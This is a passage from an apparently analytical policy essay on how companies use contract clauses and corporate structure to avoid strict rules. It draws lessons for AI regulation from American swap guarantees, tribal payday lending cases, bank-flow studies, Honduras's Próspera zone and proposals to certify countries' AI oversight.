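The AI Office can act against DeepSeek more easily because the company publishes its models for download in the Union. The Office could order DeepSeek to withdraw a model, much as Italy acted against the app, but people would still have the copies they had already saved.

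## What financial regulation shows

Companies have avoided European privacy law mostly by changing which company in the group signs the contract or makes the decisions. In two episodes in American finance, the wording of the contract mattered more. Large banks took swaps outside many American rules by deleting a promise from the contracts. Online payday lenders added clauses choosing the law of Native American tribes, but appeals courts refused to enforce the clauses.

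### Banks delete a guarantee

In an interest-rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate of interest and receives a variable rate. Businesses use swaps to protect themselves against changes in interest rates, but some swaps helped bring down large financial companies in 2008. The insurer AIG made ruinous trades through its London office, and the US government committed more than $180 billion to rescue the company. The government later recovered the money.

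Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Dealers had to report their swaps, trade the most common ones on open electronic platforms, and send them through clearing houses, which take collateral from both sides and pay if one defaults. The Act covers activities abroad if they have a "direct and significant" connection with, or effect on, American commerce. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, explained how it would apply that test in its *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement Regarding Compliance With Certain Swap Regulations* (2013). Much depended on whether an American company was a party to the swap or had guaranteed it.

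Suppose the London subsidiary of a New York bank agreed a swap with a French bank that was also a registered dealer. The American clearing and trading rules applied if the New York parent had promised to pay should its subsidiary fail, but generally not otherwise. Even without the promise, the same people could negotiate the same swap at the same price, and the subsidiary's profits and losses would still appear in the parent's accounts.

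The guidance defined a guarantee broadly, to include other formal arrangements that supported the subsidiary's ability to pay. But it did not cover a parent that had promised nothing, even if everyone expected it to step in. Levinson (2015), in *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*, reports that nearly all swap contracts had a parent guarantee at the time, and that the banks asked their clients to agree to remove it. A derivatives lawyer estimated that the five largest American banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts by the middle of 2014.

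Goldman Sachs had already tried another clause in March 2012, when it asked clients for standing permission to move their swaps among its companies around the world whenever it chose. A client could agree a swap with Goldman in New York in the morning and by the afternoon have a contract with its London company, under a different regulator.

The effect showed up in trading data. American banks' monthly share of trading in euro interest-rate swaps between dealers fell from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. Some American swap markets lost 95 per cent of their volume in less than two years. But these figures reflect where banks booked their trades, and Levinson found that American banks were trading as vigorously as before, through London.

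The banks had reasons to end the guarantees besides avoiding the rules. Their executives told Levinson that European trading venues were shutting them out to avoid CFTC regulation, and that foreign clients were threatening to leave. Their lobbying association argued that the change protected the United States, because the parent no longer had to pay. That was legally true, but clients gave up the guarantee without getting noticeably better prices, which suggests that many still expected the parent to pay. Some clients also had little choice. A hedge fund's lawyer described JP Morgan's message as "You need to sign this if you want to continue trading."

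### Regulators follow the risk, then retreat

In July 2014 the CFTC wrote to the five banks asking about the practice, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*. Treasury & Risk's *CFTC Watching Swaps Moves* (2014) reports that the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation were also reviewing the practice.

A year later, the CFTC's chairman proposed a new test: whether an American parent included the foreign dealer in its consolidated accounts, which combine the finances of a whole corporate group. He argued in *Statement of Chairman Timothy G. Massad on Cross Border Margin* (Massad, 2015) that losses abroad could reach the parent even if it had guaranteed nothing. Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rules Regarding the Cross-Border Application* describes the idea as a response to the deleted guarantees.

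The CFTC's final rule, *Margin Requirements for Uncleared Swaps for Swap Dealers and Major Swap Participants* (2016), adopted this test. Banking associations had objected that a parent with no legal duty to pay might well decide not to, which made the link to the United States too uncertain. The CFTC agreed that rescuing a subsidiary would be a business decision, but replied that the subsidiary's losses would affect the parent's finances either way.

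The rule covered only margin, the collateral that the two sides post for swaps that do not go through a clearing house. A bank could therefore still avoid the clearing and trading rules by leaving out the guarantee. The CFTC's *Cross-Border Application of the Registration Thresholds and External Business Conduct Standards* (October 2016) proposed extending the test to dealer registration.

In 2020, under a new chairman, the CFTC adopted a narrower rule instead. A guarantee now counted only if the other side had a legal right to collect from the guarantor. Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that had lobbied for the banks, described an earlier draft of this definition as "narrower—but much clearer" in *CFTC Proposes Revision and Codification of Cross-Border Swaps Guidance*. The rule also replaced the consolidated-accounts test with one that covered large subsidiaries that posed significant risks,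 unless the US Federal Reserve supervised their parent.

Chairman Tarbert defended the rule in *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of Final Cross-Border Swap*, arguing that the CFTC should concentrate on risks for which no other American regulator was responsible. Commissioner Berkovitz disagreed in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on the Final Rule* (2020), pointing out that the CFTC itself had expected the new category to include "few, if any" companies. His data showed that several American banks booked more than 10 per cent of their swaps with other banks through foreign subsidiaries, and some close to half. He also argued that Congress had deliberately required both bank supervision and swap rules after 2008 because supervision alone had failed. That is a strong reply, although Tarbert was right that these subsidiaries were still subject to some supervision.

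In a December 2025 letter, CFTC staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that also used the 2020 definition of a guarantee for clearing, trading, reporting and margin (CFTC 2025). Sidley (2026) welcomes the change and notes that it narrows the range of transactions and companies under American swap rules. The letter does not address the consolidated-accounts test for margin, but for most other purposes deleting the guarantee works at least as well as it did in 2014.

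The deleted guarantee has a close counterpart in AI law. The European Commission lets some duties depend on what a licence contains, such as a term clearly excluding use in the EU or for recruitment. Regulators should expect developers to add such terms even where they change nobody's behaviour, much as banks deleted guarantees that clients expected them to honour anyway.

### Payday lenders choose tribal law

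Many American states cap the interest on small loans. Native American tribes have their own governments and courts, and states generally cannot sue them without their consent. Some online lenders therefore worked with tribes or their members and wrote contracts that replaced state law with tribal law.

James Hayes of Virginia borrowed $2,600 from Western Sky, a company owned by a member of the Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe in South Dakota. The annual rate was about 139 per cent, compared with Virginia's general limit of 12 per cent, and he was due to repay around $14,000 over four years. His contract applied only tribal law, expressly excluded state and federal law, and sent disputes to arbitration by a representative of the tribe. Other courts had found that the tribe ran no such arbitration. Borrowers could ask a commercial arbitration company to administer the case instead, but it also had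 to apply tribal law.

Hayes sued Delbert, the company collecting the debt, under federal law. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, refused to send him to arbitration (*Hayes v. Delbert*, 2016). It held that a company may choose the law for its contracts but may not turn that into a "choice of no law clause". The court also declined to remove the offending sentences and enforce the rest, because avoiding federal law was the point of the arbitration agreement.

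In *Gingras v. Think Finance* (2019), two women in Vermont sued over loans from Plain Green, a lender owned by the Chippewa Cree Tribe of Montana. The annual rates reached more than 370 per cent, while Vermont allowed at most 24 per cent. The women alleged that Think Finance, a Texas company, really ran the business and that the tribe received 4.5 per cent of the revenue. The contract let borrowers choose a well-known arbitration company, but the arbitrator had to apply tribal law and a tribal court could overturn the award. The Second Circuit refused to enforce this agreement too. It also allowed the women to seek an order against the tribe's officials to stop future violations, although they could not sue the tribe itself.

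The lender in *Williams v. Medley* (2020) belonged to the Otoe-Missouria Tribe of Oklahoma and charged borrowers in Pennsylvania several hundred per cent interest a year. Its contract mentioned federal law, but the Third Circuit concluded that arbitrators could decide borrowers' claims only under tribal law. The court refused to enforce the arbitration agreement because it waived borrowers' federal rights in advance.

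All three contracts failed because they left borrowers no way to use federal statutes. The American investors in Lloyd's, by contrast, had to sue in England because courts thought English law gave them adequate remedies. An AI developer's clause choosing Singapore law and arbitration looks more like the Lloyd's contracts, unless it expressly excludes American law. A careful drafter would omit that exclusion and hope the arbitrators applied only Singapore law.

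The doctrine also mainly protects federal rights, whereas interest caps are state law. Borrowers could partly get around this because the federal racketeering statute prohibits running a business that lends at more than twice the legal rate and collecting such debts, so state caps helped define a federal violation. Congress has passed no comparable statute for AI, so someone relying only on a state's AI law might find it harder to defeat a clause choosing foreign arbitration.

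Regulators could sue without going to arbitration. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued CashCall, a Californian company that had funded and bought Western Sky's loans. In 2016 a federal judge held that CashCall was the real lender and that the borrowers' home states' laws applied, despite the contracts' choice of tribal law. In 2023 the court ordered CashCall to repay about $134 million and pay a $33 million penalty. The bureau could collect because CashCall was an American company, unlike a developer with all its assets abroad.

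### Three studies of banks and lighter rules

These episodes show what some companies did, but not how strongly businesses in general respond to lighter foreign rules. Economists have studied banking more closely than most industries because banks report where they lend and trade.

In a 2012 article on regulatory arbitrage and international bank flows, Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma tracked money moving from banks in 26 countries to 120 recipient countries between 1996 and 2007. They compared these flows with differences in how strictly each pair of countries regulated banks. More money went to countries with lighter rules, and the link was much stronger where the recipient was a developed country that protected property and creditors well.

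Steven Ongena, Alexander Popov and Gregory Udell (2013) studied how much risk banks took when lending abroad, rather than how much they lent. They matched 9,613 companies in 16 countries, mostly in central and eastern Europe, with 155 banks that had branches nearby, then compared the banks' lending standards with the rules in their home countries. Banks tended to lend more loosely abroad if their home country restricted their activities more tightly or required more capital. They also tended to do so if their home country made it easier for competitors to enter the market, so strict regulation was not the only influence. Better supervision at home weakened these effects.

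A newer study, *Unintended Consequences of the Global Derivatives Market Reform* (Gandré, Mariathasan and colleagues, 2021), measures the swaps episode itself. It uses quarterly figures, mainly from 2010 to 2015, on the interest-rate swaps that the five largest American dealers held through subsidiaries in 18 countries. It scores each country from 0 to 5 by how many parts, such as central clearing, of an internationally agreed reform the country had fully adopted. It then tests whether the banks held fewer swaps where the score was higher, controlling for differences such as national income and the size of the local market.

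Each additional part of the reform that a country adopted was associated with a fall in the share of a bank's swaps held there. The fall was 11.2 percentage points with few statistical controls and 3.3 points with the most. Both figures can exceed the average share of 2.2 per cent because the calculation gives large subsidiaries more weight, so the estimates mostly describe the main trading centres. Clearing and capital rules, which cost banks the most, had larger effects than rules on electronic trading, which may even have attracted business.

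In the abstract of the version they published in 2024, Gandré and colleagues report that the banks shifted "up to 60%" of their activity. That is not an average but close to the figure for Citigroup, which moved the most. The shift partly reversed after 2015, as other countries adopted the reform.

None of these studies can isolate the effect of a contract clause. The first two do not cover contracts. The third cannot separate swaps that moved because a bank deleted a guarantee from swaps it booked with a subsidiary at a client's request. It also does not record which law governed each swap.

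The results probably exaggerate how easily an AI business could move. Apart from regulation, it matters little where a bank books a standard swap, so the bank can change the location with some paperwork. The Texan developer can train its ranking system anywhere, but to earn money from the Spanish employer it has to supply a system whose output people use in Madrid.

### Duties for the whole corporate group

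The CFTC's consolidated-accounts test depended on who owned the dealer, regardless of the swap's wording. Similarly, California counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether an AI developer is large enough for its heaviest duties, and the AI Office's powers also take account of corporate groups.

Legislators could go further and make parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' obligations, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done for companies structured to limit liability. Suppose the Texan developer set up a Singapore subsidiary with almost no assets and had it sign the Spanish licence. The AI Act would cover the subsidiary, but Spain might struggle to obtain test records or money from it. Such a rule could make the parent responsible for both, although Spain would still have to enforce it in Texas.

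The comparison with banking fails because the losses fall on different people. If a bank's London subsidiary loses money on swaps, the loss appears in the parent's accounts, and a rescue may cost the parent's home country. If an AI system wrongly rejects an applicant in Madrid, she bears the loss, and it appears in nobody's accounts. A developer can also license its model to an independent company, which a rule for corporate groups would not cover. The AI Act's rule on where people use a system's output suits that case better, because it applies where the harm occurs, regardless of who owns the company.

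### Rules against evasion

Dodd-Frank also lets the CFTC regulate foreign activities that violate its anti-evasion rules. The 2013 guidance addressed one common method of evasion by covering *conduit affiliates*. Suppose a London subsidiary agreed a swap with a French bank and then the reverse swap with its New York parent. The subsidiary's gains and losses would cancel out, leaving the parent with the risk. If this happened regularly, the CFTC could treat the subsidiary as a conduit, even without a guarantee. The 2020 rule dropped this category for the requirements it covered.

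Yew and colleagues imagine an arrangement in which only a decision based on an AI system's output reaches Europe. A conduit rule for AI could address this. If a company abroad regularly turned AI rankings into hiring decisions for a Spanish employer, the rule would treat those decisions as the system's output. Applying such a rule would be clearer than relying on the statement of purpose in the Act's preamble.

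A comparable AI rule would be much harder to enforce than its financial counterpart. Dealers have to report swaps to central databases, and an analyst first noticed from market data that the banks' trades were missing. But an employer can email a rejection from Mexico City without mentioning that software ranked the applicant. Regulators would need records of when companies used the system and who received the results.

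A test based on motive would also be weak, because it is difficult to accuse a company of evasion for doing what the law and published policy allow. The banks' lawyer told Levinson that the banks had followed the law and the CFTC's stated policy. Regulators can avoid that argument by defining the arrangement they want to cover, as the conduit test did.

### Accepting foreign rules if they are equivalent

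A company that faces two similar sets of rules has a reason to move business out of reach of one of them. Financial regulators reduce that incentive by letting foreign companies, or their own companies' subsidiaries abroad, follow local rules instead if those rules are good enough. American regulators call this *substituted compliance*, and the EU calls it *equivalence*. Under the 2016 margin rule, the London subsidiary could often post collateral under European rules once the CFTC had found them comparable. Massad stressed in *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad on the Cross-Border Application* that either the American rule or a comparable one would then apply to American banks' foreign subsidiaries.

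Deciding what counts as comparable is difficult. ISDA's *Summer Reading* (2015), from the derivatives industry's association, complained that technical differences had stalled some decisions and called for regulators to compare broad outcomes instead. Berkovitz thought the 2020 rule went too far in that direction. The rule allowed the CFTC to accept a foreign system if only "some or all" of its standards were comparable, and no longer required them to be as comprehensive as American ones. Governments can also use equivalence decisions to apply political pressure. In July 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over a wider treaty.

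AI law already has a small example in California's SB 53, which lets the state accept compliance with a designated federal standard in place of its own rules on reporting safety incidents. The EU could similarly accept a report filed in South Korea if it contained the same information and arrived as quickly.

Equivalence for safety testing would be much riskier. Regulators can compare two margin rules by calculating how much collateral each requires for the same swap, but they have no similar way to measure whether two countries' tests would find the same bias in a CV-ranking system. The main economies had also agreed on the outline of the swaps reform before they began judging each other's versions, and they still took most of a decade to adopt it. If the EU accepted the rules of a country with no inspectors, the Texan developer could avoid the AI Act by complying with a statute that nobody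 enforced.

### Licences and access to payments

A bank needs a licence, and to make payments it usually needs an account at the central bank, either its own or through another bank. Supervisors can examine its books and restrict its business without first winning a lawsuit. Tarbert could therefore argue that a subsidiary outside the CFTC's rules was still under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Most AI developers need neither a licence nor a central-bank account, so if an AI rule has a gap, there may be no second regulator to cover it.

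New York used banks' dependence on regulators against the tribal lenders. In August 2013 its financial regulator ordered 35 online lenders to stop making illegal loans to New Yorkers, and asked 117 banks to help cut them off from the electronic payment system. A lender cannot easily collect without access to borrowers' bank accounts, whatever law its contract names. Two tribes sued, but in 2014 a federal appeals court declined to block the campaign while the case continued.

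An AI regulator could try the same with the cloud companies that run a developer's system or the banks that process its customers' payments. This would work best against a paid service running on rented computers, and worst against downloaded open-weight models. It could also harm lawful businesses, because a cloud company that fears its regulator may drop a small customer rather than check whether an accusation against it is true.

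## Whether private choice weakens public AI safety rules

A developer that can choose its court, its governing law and the most it will ever pay may leave people less safe than a country's AI statutes suggest. This worry depends on four premises:

1. Companies gain by avoiding strict AI rules.
2. Contract clauses let them do so.
3. Private claims matter to safety, because regulators cannot do the work alone.
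4. Strict countries cannot respond cheaply.

### What companies gain

Differences in copyright law give companies a clear reason to avoid strict rules. Authors can opt out of AI training in the EU but not in the United States, where courts ask whether the use is fair. Poesen points out in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* that a developer can therefore train a model on American servers and sell it in Europe.

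Several scholars reply that the AI Act prevents developers from avoiding EU copyright law this way, since it requires them to have a policy for complying with that law, and the policy would be meaningless if the law did not apply to the training. Poesen disagrees because the Act requires only the policy. He also considers applying the law of the country where the copied work was stored, or of the country where the developer lives. But authors could then change which law applies by moving their files, and developers could do so by moving to another country, so he suggests looking at where the copying has its effects.

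Many companies do not choose their law so carefully. In Sommerfeld's survey evidence, most German companies had never used foreign law to escape strict rules at home. A company that breaks a rule can also lose a sale. A Spanish employer, for example, has little use for recruitment software that it cannot lawfully run. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that certification helps systems reach foreign markets and spares companies from proving the same thing in every country.

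But a few large companies can matter more than the average company, as when American banks moved their swaps to London. The gain from avoiding a rule is also largest where customers do not care whether the supplier follows it. For example, the employer has no particular reason to ask whose novels the developer copied.

### The market for law

Contract clauses work well between the parties who sign them. Newman and Sawicki write that online terms can "eliminate entire causes of action". Contract clauses do not bind regulators or people outside the contract, although some public duties depend on what a contract contains, as the banks' deleted guarantees showed.

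The American law professors O'Hara and Ribstein (2000) argue that parties should be able to choose their governing law as far as practicable, because clear rules let them find out easily, before they act, which law applies. They argue that this freedom also leads countries and states to compete to offer better laws. In their view, a legislature that wants to protect a regulation from this competition should pass an explicit statute, so that judges do not have to weigh the state's interests case by case.

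The two professors developed the argument in their 2009 book *The Law Market*, and they acknowledge that it has drawbacks. Vanderbilt University (2009) reports O'Hara's view that the law market, as it currently operates, can limit a government's ability to enforce regulations and protect third parties from harm.

Muir Watt (2012), in *Private International Law Beyond the Schism*, is much more critical. Private international law decides which country's courts and law govern a cross-border dispute between private parties, and lawyers in the field tend to treat it as separate from politics. She thinks this separation gives "immunity and impunity to abusers of private sovereignty", meaning companies whose power over other people resembles a government's. Her examples include credit-rating agencies, multinational agribusinesses and the bodies that set technical standards. In a summary on Conflict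 of Laws (2012), she argues that freeing powerful private interests in the name of autonomy has left "gaping holes in global governance". She wants the field to use human rights, and its long experience with foreign legal systems, to control that power.

Her criticism fits the American cruise cases, where courts sent passengers abroad despite a statute that protected them at home. It fits the AI Act less well, because legislators defined the Act's reach without regard to contracts. O'Hara and Ribstein could cite the Act as an example of the explicit legislation they recommend.

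The two sides differ most over what should happen when a statute is silent. O'Hara and Ribstein would let the contract stand, while Muir Watt would not let courts treat the matter as purely private. AI law will often be silent. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) warns that by the time legislators pass a statute, the market may have moved on to the next generation of systems. In the meantime, a rule that upholds the contract favours the company that drafted it, but if judges can improvise, a careful developer cannot tell in advance what it owes.

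### Why private claims matter to safety

Employment law shows how little a public agency may be able to do alone. In a footnote to *Waffle House*, the US Supreme Court noted that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission received almost 80,000 complaints in 2000, found reasonable cause in about 8,200 and filed 291 lawsuits. The Court estimated that the agency brought less than 2 per cent of discrimination claims in federal court, so nearly all the rest depended on people who could sign away their right to sue.

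AI regulators may do better, since the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model before anyone complains. Private claims also have weaknesses that do not come from contract law. In a 1984 article, the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better than safety regulation when a company knows more about a danger than the regulator does. Liability also costs less to administer, because courts act only after somebody has suffered harm. He argued that regulation works better when the company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue.

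The Texan developer knows its ranking system much better than a Spanish inspector does, which is a reason to hold it liable for its mistakes. But the rejected applicant in Madrid may never learn that software marked her down, and her lost chance at a job may be worth less than a lawyer's fee. Shavell concluded that countries generally need both liability and regulation.

Regulators also learn from lawsuits, and lose that information if a clause moves the case into confidential arbitration.

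### What it costs to respond

The main reason to think that a large market can protect its rules with little effort is the Brussels effect, which the law professor Anu Bradford described in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. A company that wants European customers must follow European rules for what it sells them. If making several versions of a product costs more than following the strictest rule everywhere, the company follows that rule worldwide. The EU then influences products in Brazil, for example, without signing a treaty or asking a Brazilian court for help.

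Bradford does not expect this to happen with every rule. The market must be large, its rules strict, and its regulators able to enforce them. What they regulate must also be hard to move. Banks can easily move swaps to another jurisdiction, for example, but consumers in Madrid will not emigrate to escape the AI Act. Treating each market separately must also be difficult or expensive for the company.

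Only some parts of an AI product are hard to vary from country to country. If a laboratory removes European authors' work from its training data, all its customers get a model trained without that work, unless the laboratory pays to train a second one. Contract terms are much easier to vary. A company can cap its liability at $100 in Texas and leave the cap out in Spain at almost no cost. European rules on how developers build models may therefore spread to other countries, while European rules on developers' liability for harm mostly stay in Europe.

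Smaller countries cannot count on the Brussels effect. A developer might leave a market of ten million people rather than comply, and the government would then have to decide whether its rule was worth losing the product. A country of any size can easily pass anti-waiver rules, but collecting money from a company with no local assets is expensive even for the EU.

### Choosing a regulator in Honduras

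In Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, companies can choose their regulations as well as their contract law. Honduras created the legal framework for such zones, known as ZEDEs, in 2013. CSIS's *Engines of Prosperity*, a favourable account from a Washington think tank, explains that a zone could copy laws and regulatory regimes from several countries at once.

According to Próspera, a company there can adopt the rules that Honduras, the United States or one of dozens of other countries applies to its industry. It can also propose its own rules, and if the zone's council approves them, other companies in that industry may use them too. A company that does neither comes under the zone's common-law code. Private insurers do most of the enforcement. Spear's, a British wealth magazine, reports that companies that write their own rules must insure against breaking them.

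In theory, an insurer will inspect its customers about as much as is worthwhile, because it pays for both inspections and accidents. This could work for delivery drones that sometimes hit parked cars, where the insurer has claims data and can afford to pay. It works less well for rare disasters. If a policy covers $10 million and an accident causes $500 million of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to worry about the other $490 million. It may also have no past cases from which to estimate the risk of a new AI system.

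The promoter also has an interest in attracting businesses. Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), its pleading in a case against Honduras, describes how the company developed the zone's rules, which now exceed 4,000 pages. The law on the zones required arbitration of contract disputes, and the group set up an arbitration centre partly to profit from handling these disputes.

If the Texan developer moved to Roatán and chose the lightest rules available, the applicant in Madrid would lose little, because the AI Act would still cover the system and Spanish law would still govern her claim against the developer. The choice would matter more to people near the laboratory and to anyone harmed by research that never became a product in Europe.

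In April 2022, Honduras repealed the statute authorizing the zone. In September 2024, its Supreme Court declared such zones unconstitutional, according to Reuters' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024). The promoter calls the ruling deeply flawed and points out that the Supreme Court had upheld the framework in 2014. It also says Honduras has not forced the zone to stop operating.

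That was still roughly the position in September 2026. *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) described the zones as "legally void", yet Próspera had just appointed its own civil prosecutor. *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Honduras's attorney general considered the appointment unlawful and was preparing a legal response. After his office filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, the zone asked the government for talks, according to *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (El Heraldo, 2026).

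The promoter and two related companies have asked a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states, to order Honduras to restore their rights or pay $1.63 billion. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) gives an older figure of $10.8 billion. One of Honduras's objections is that Próspera did not comply with the zone law when it was set up. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), the tribunal refused to decide the objections before the rest of the case, because the main ones overlapped with it and the others would not end it.

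Honduras used explicit legislation, as O'Hara and Ribstein recommend, to end companies' choice of rules. It now faces a claim worth roughly 4 per cent of its annual output. Much of that claim rests on a promise to keep the zone's legal framework stable for 50 years, which Honduras confirmed in a 2021 contract with the promoter. A country that never promises AI companies stable rules can change its rules with much less risk of such a claim.

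### Who suffers the harm

The four-premise argument is strongest when the victim is a business that signed the contract. The Spanish employer is bound by the foreign seat, the confidentiality promise and the liability cap. These terms can affect public safety as well as how two companies divide a loss, because a business customer's claim is often how the developer comes to pay for harm to other people.

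Suppose 40 Spanish employers each pay €10,000 for the ranking system and later pay a rejected applicant €30,000 in compensation. If they could recover all the compensation from the developer, it would owe them €1.2 million. Fixing the system before release would have cost €500,000, so the developer would have had good reason to fix it. If each licence caps liability at the fees paid, the developer owes at most €400,000, so leaving the fault in place is cheaper than fixing it.

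Defenders of free choice would reply that employers will pay less for software with a low liability cap. That would restore some of the developer's incentive only if employers could tell before buying how often the system discriminates, and few can.

The argument is also strong for consumers, at least in the United States. A chatbot user who must arbitrate alone for at most $100 will usually give up, and she had no chance to negotiate those terms. The argument mostly fails for the chatbot subscriber in Seville, who can sue at home under Spanish consumer law. An American legislature could give its own consumers similar protection without a foreign government's help.

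The argument is weakest for strangers and the public at large, because the licence does not bind the applicant in Madrid or the people an AI-assisted cyberattack might leave without electricity. Caps can still reduce the developer's incentive to protect them, as in the example of the 40 employers, but the direct effect is small.

Choosing permissive rules by contract has almost no direct effect on how much victims recover after a catastrophe. Suppose a developer with assets of $5 billion releases a model that helps someone cause $200 billion of damage. Even if all the developer's waivers were void, victims could recover at most 2.5 per cent of their losses from it. Preventing such a disaster depends on what the developer must do before release and whether a regulator can inspect its work.

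Contracts can weaken public AI safety rules mainly when they hide warnings from regulators. A confidential arbitration about an early failure, or an agreement that stops a safety researcher from speaking out, could keep a regulator from acting in time.

### Certifying countries

If a developer moves abroad to escape a regulator, other countries can make access to their markets depend on how the developer's new home country regulates AI. In August 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies, checking whether each country's oversight of civilian AI met agreed minimum standards. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them.

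*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) compares similar import restrictions with those in aviation, where governments keep out flights from countries that lack international certification. In practice, the United Nations aviation agency audits countries' safety oversight, and governments such as the United States decide for themselves whether to restrict a country's airlines.

If the Texan developer moved to an uncertified country to avoid safety tests, Spain could refuse its products instead of trying to collect a fine there, and every other participating country would refuse them too. Certification could also cover training and internal testing, which the AI Act mostly does not regulate until a product reaches the market. The developer's home regulator could inspect its laboratory without needing powers abroad. This makes certification more useful against catastrophic risk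 than any reform of contract law.

The drawbacks would be considerable. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that countries agree on standards slowly while AI changes fast, and that governments may fear inspections will reveal state secrets. Customs officers can stop a shipment of aircraft parts, but they cannot see whether an uncertified model designed the parts or stop someone from downloading the model's weights. A ban would also be hard to use against the most important AI-producing countries. If the United States failed an audit, few governments would cut their own companies off from American models, and those that did could expect retaliation.

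The system would probably not cover military AI, since the proposal concerns civilian AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that many national AI frameworks already exclude defence and national security.

More recent proposals mostly involve certifying AI systems or licensing the bodies that check them, which demands less of governments. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* proposes extending existing international accreditation networks to AI, so that one country can rely on a certificate from another. In June 2026 Connecticut enacted a pilot programme in which independent organisations will assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety objectives, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap*. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* comes closer to assessing countries. Its criteria include international recognition of certificates, joint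 investigations, and decisions against foreign AI providers, but a poor rating does not close any market.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes letting companies choose among private regulators licensed by governments. A company that chose a regulator with licences in several countries would gain access to all those countries. The United States and China could both take part without agreeing on detailed technical standards. This resembles Próspera's use of insurers, except that the governments whose people bear the risk would decide which regulators to license. A company could still choose the most lenient regulator, so governments would have to check the regulators' work and withdraw licences from those that missed dangerous faults.

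Certifying individual AI systems helps careful companies sell abroad, but does little about a country that tolerates dangerous research. Certifying whole countries puts pressure on such a government, but also hurts careful companies based there. A start-up in Tegucigalpa with a safe product could lose its foreign customers because Honduras had too few inspectors. The international organisation could inspect such companies directly, but it would then need many more inspectors.
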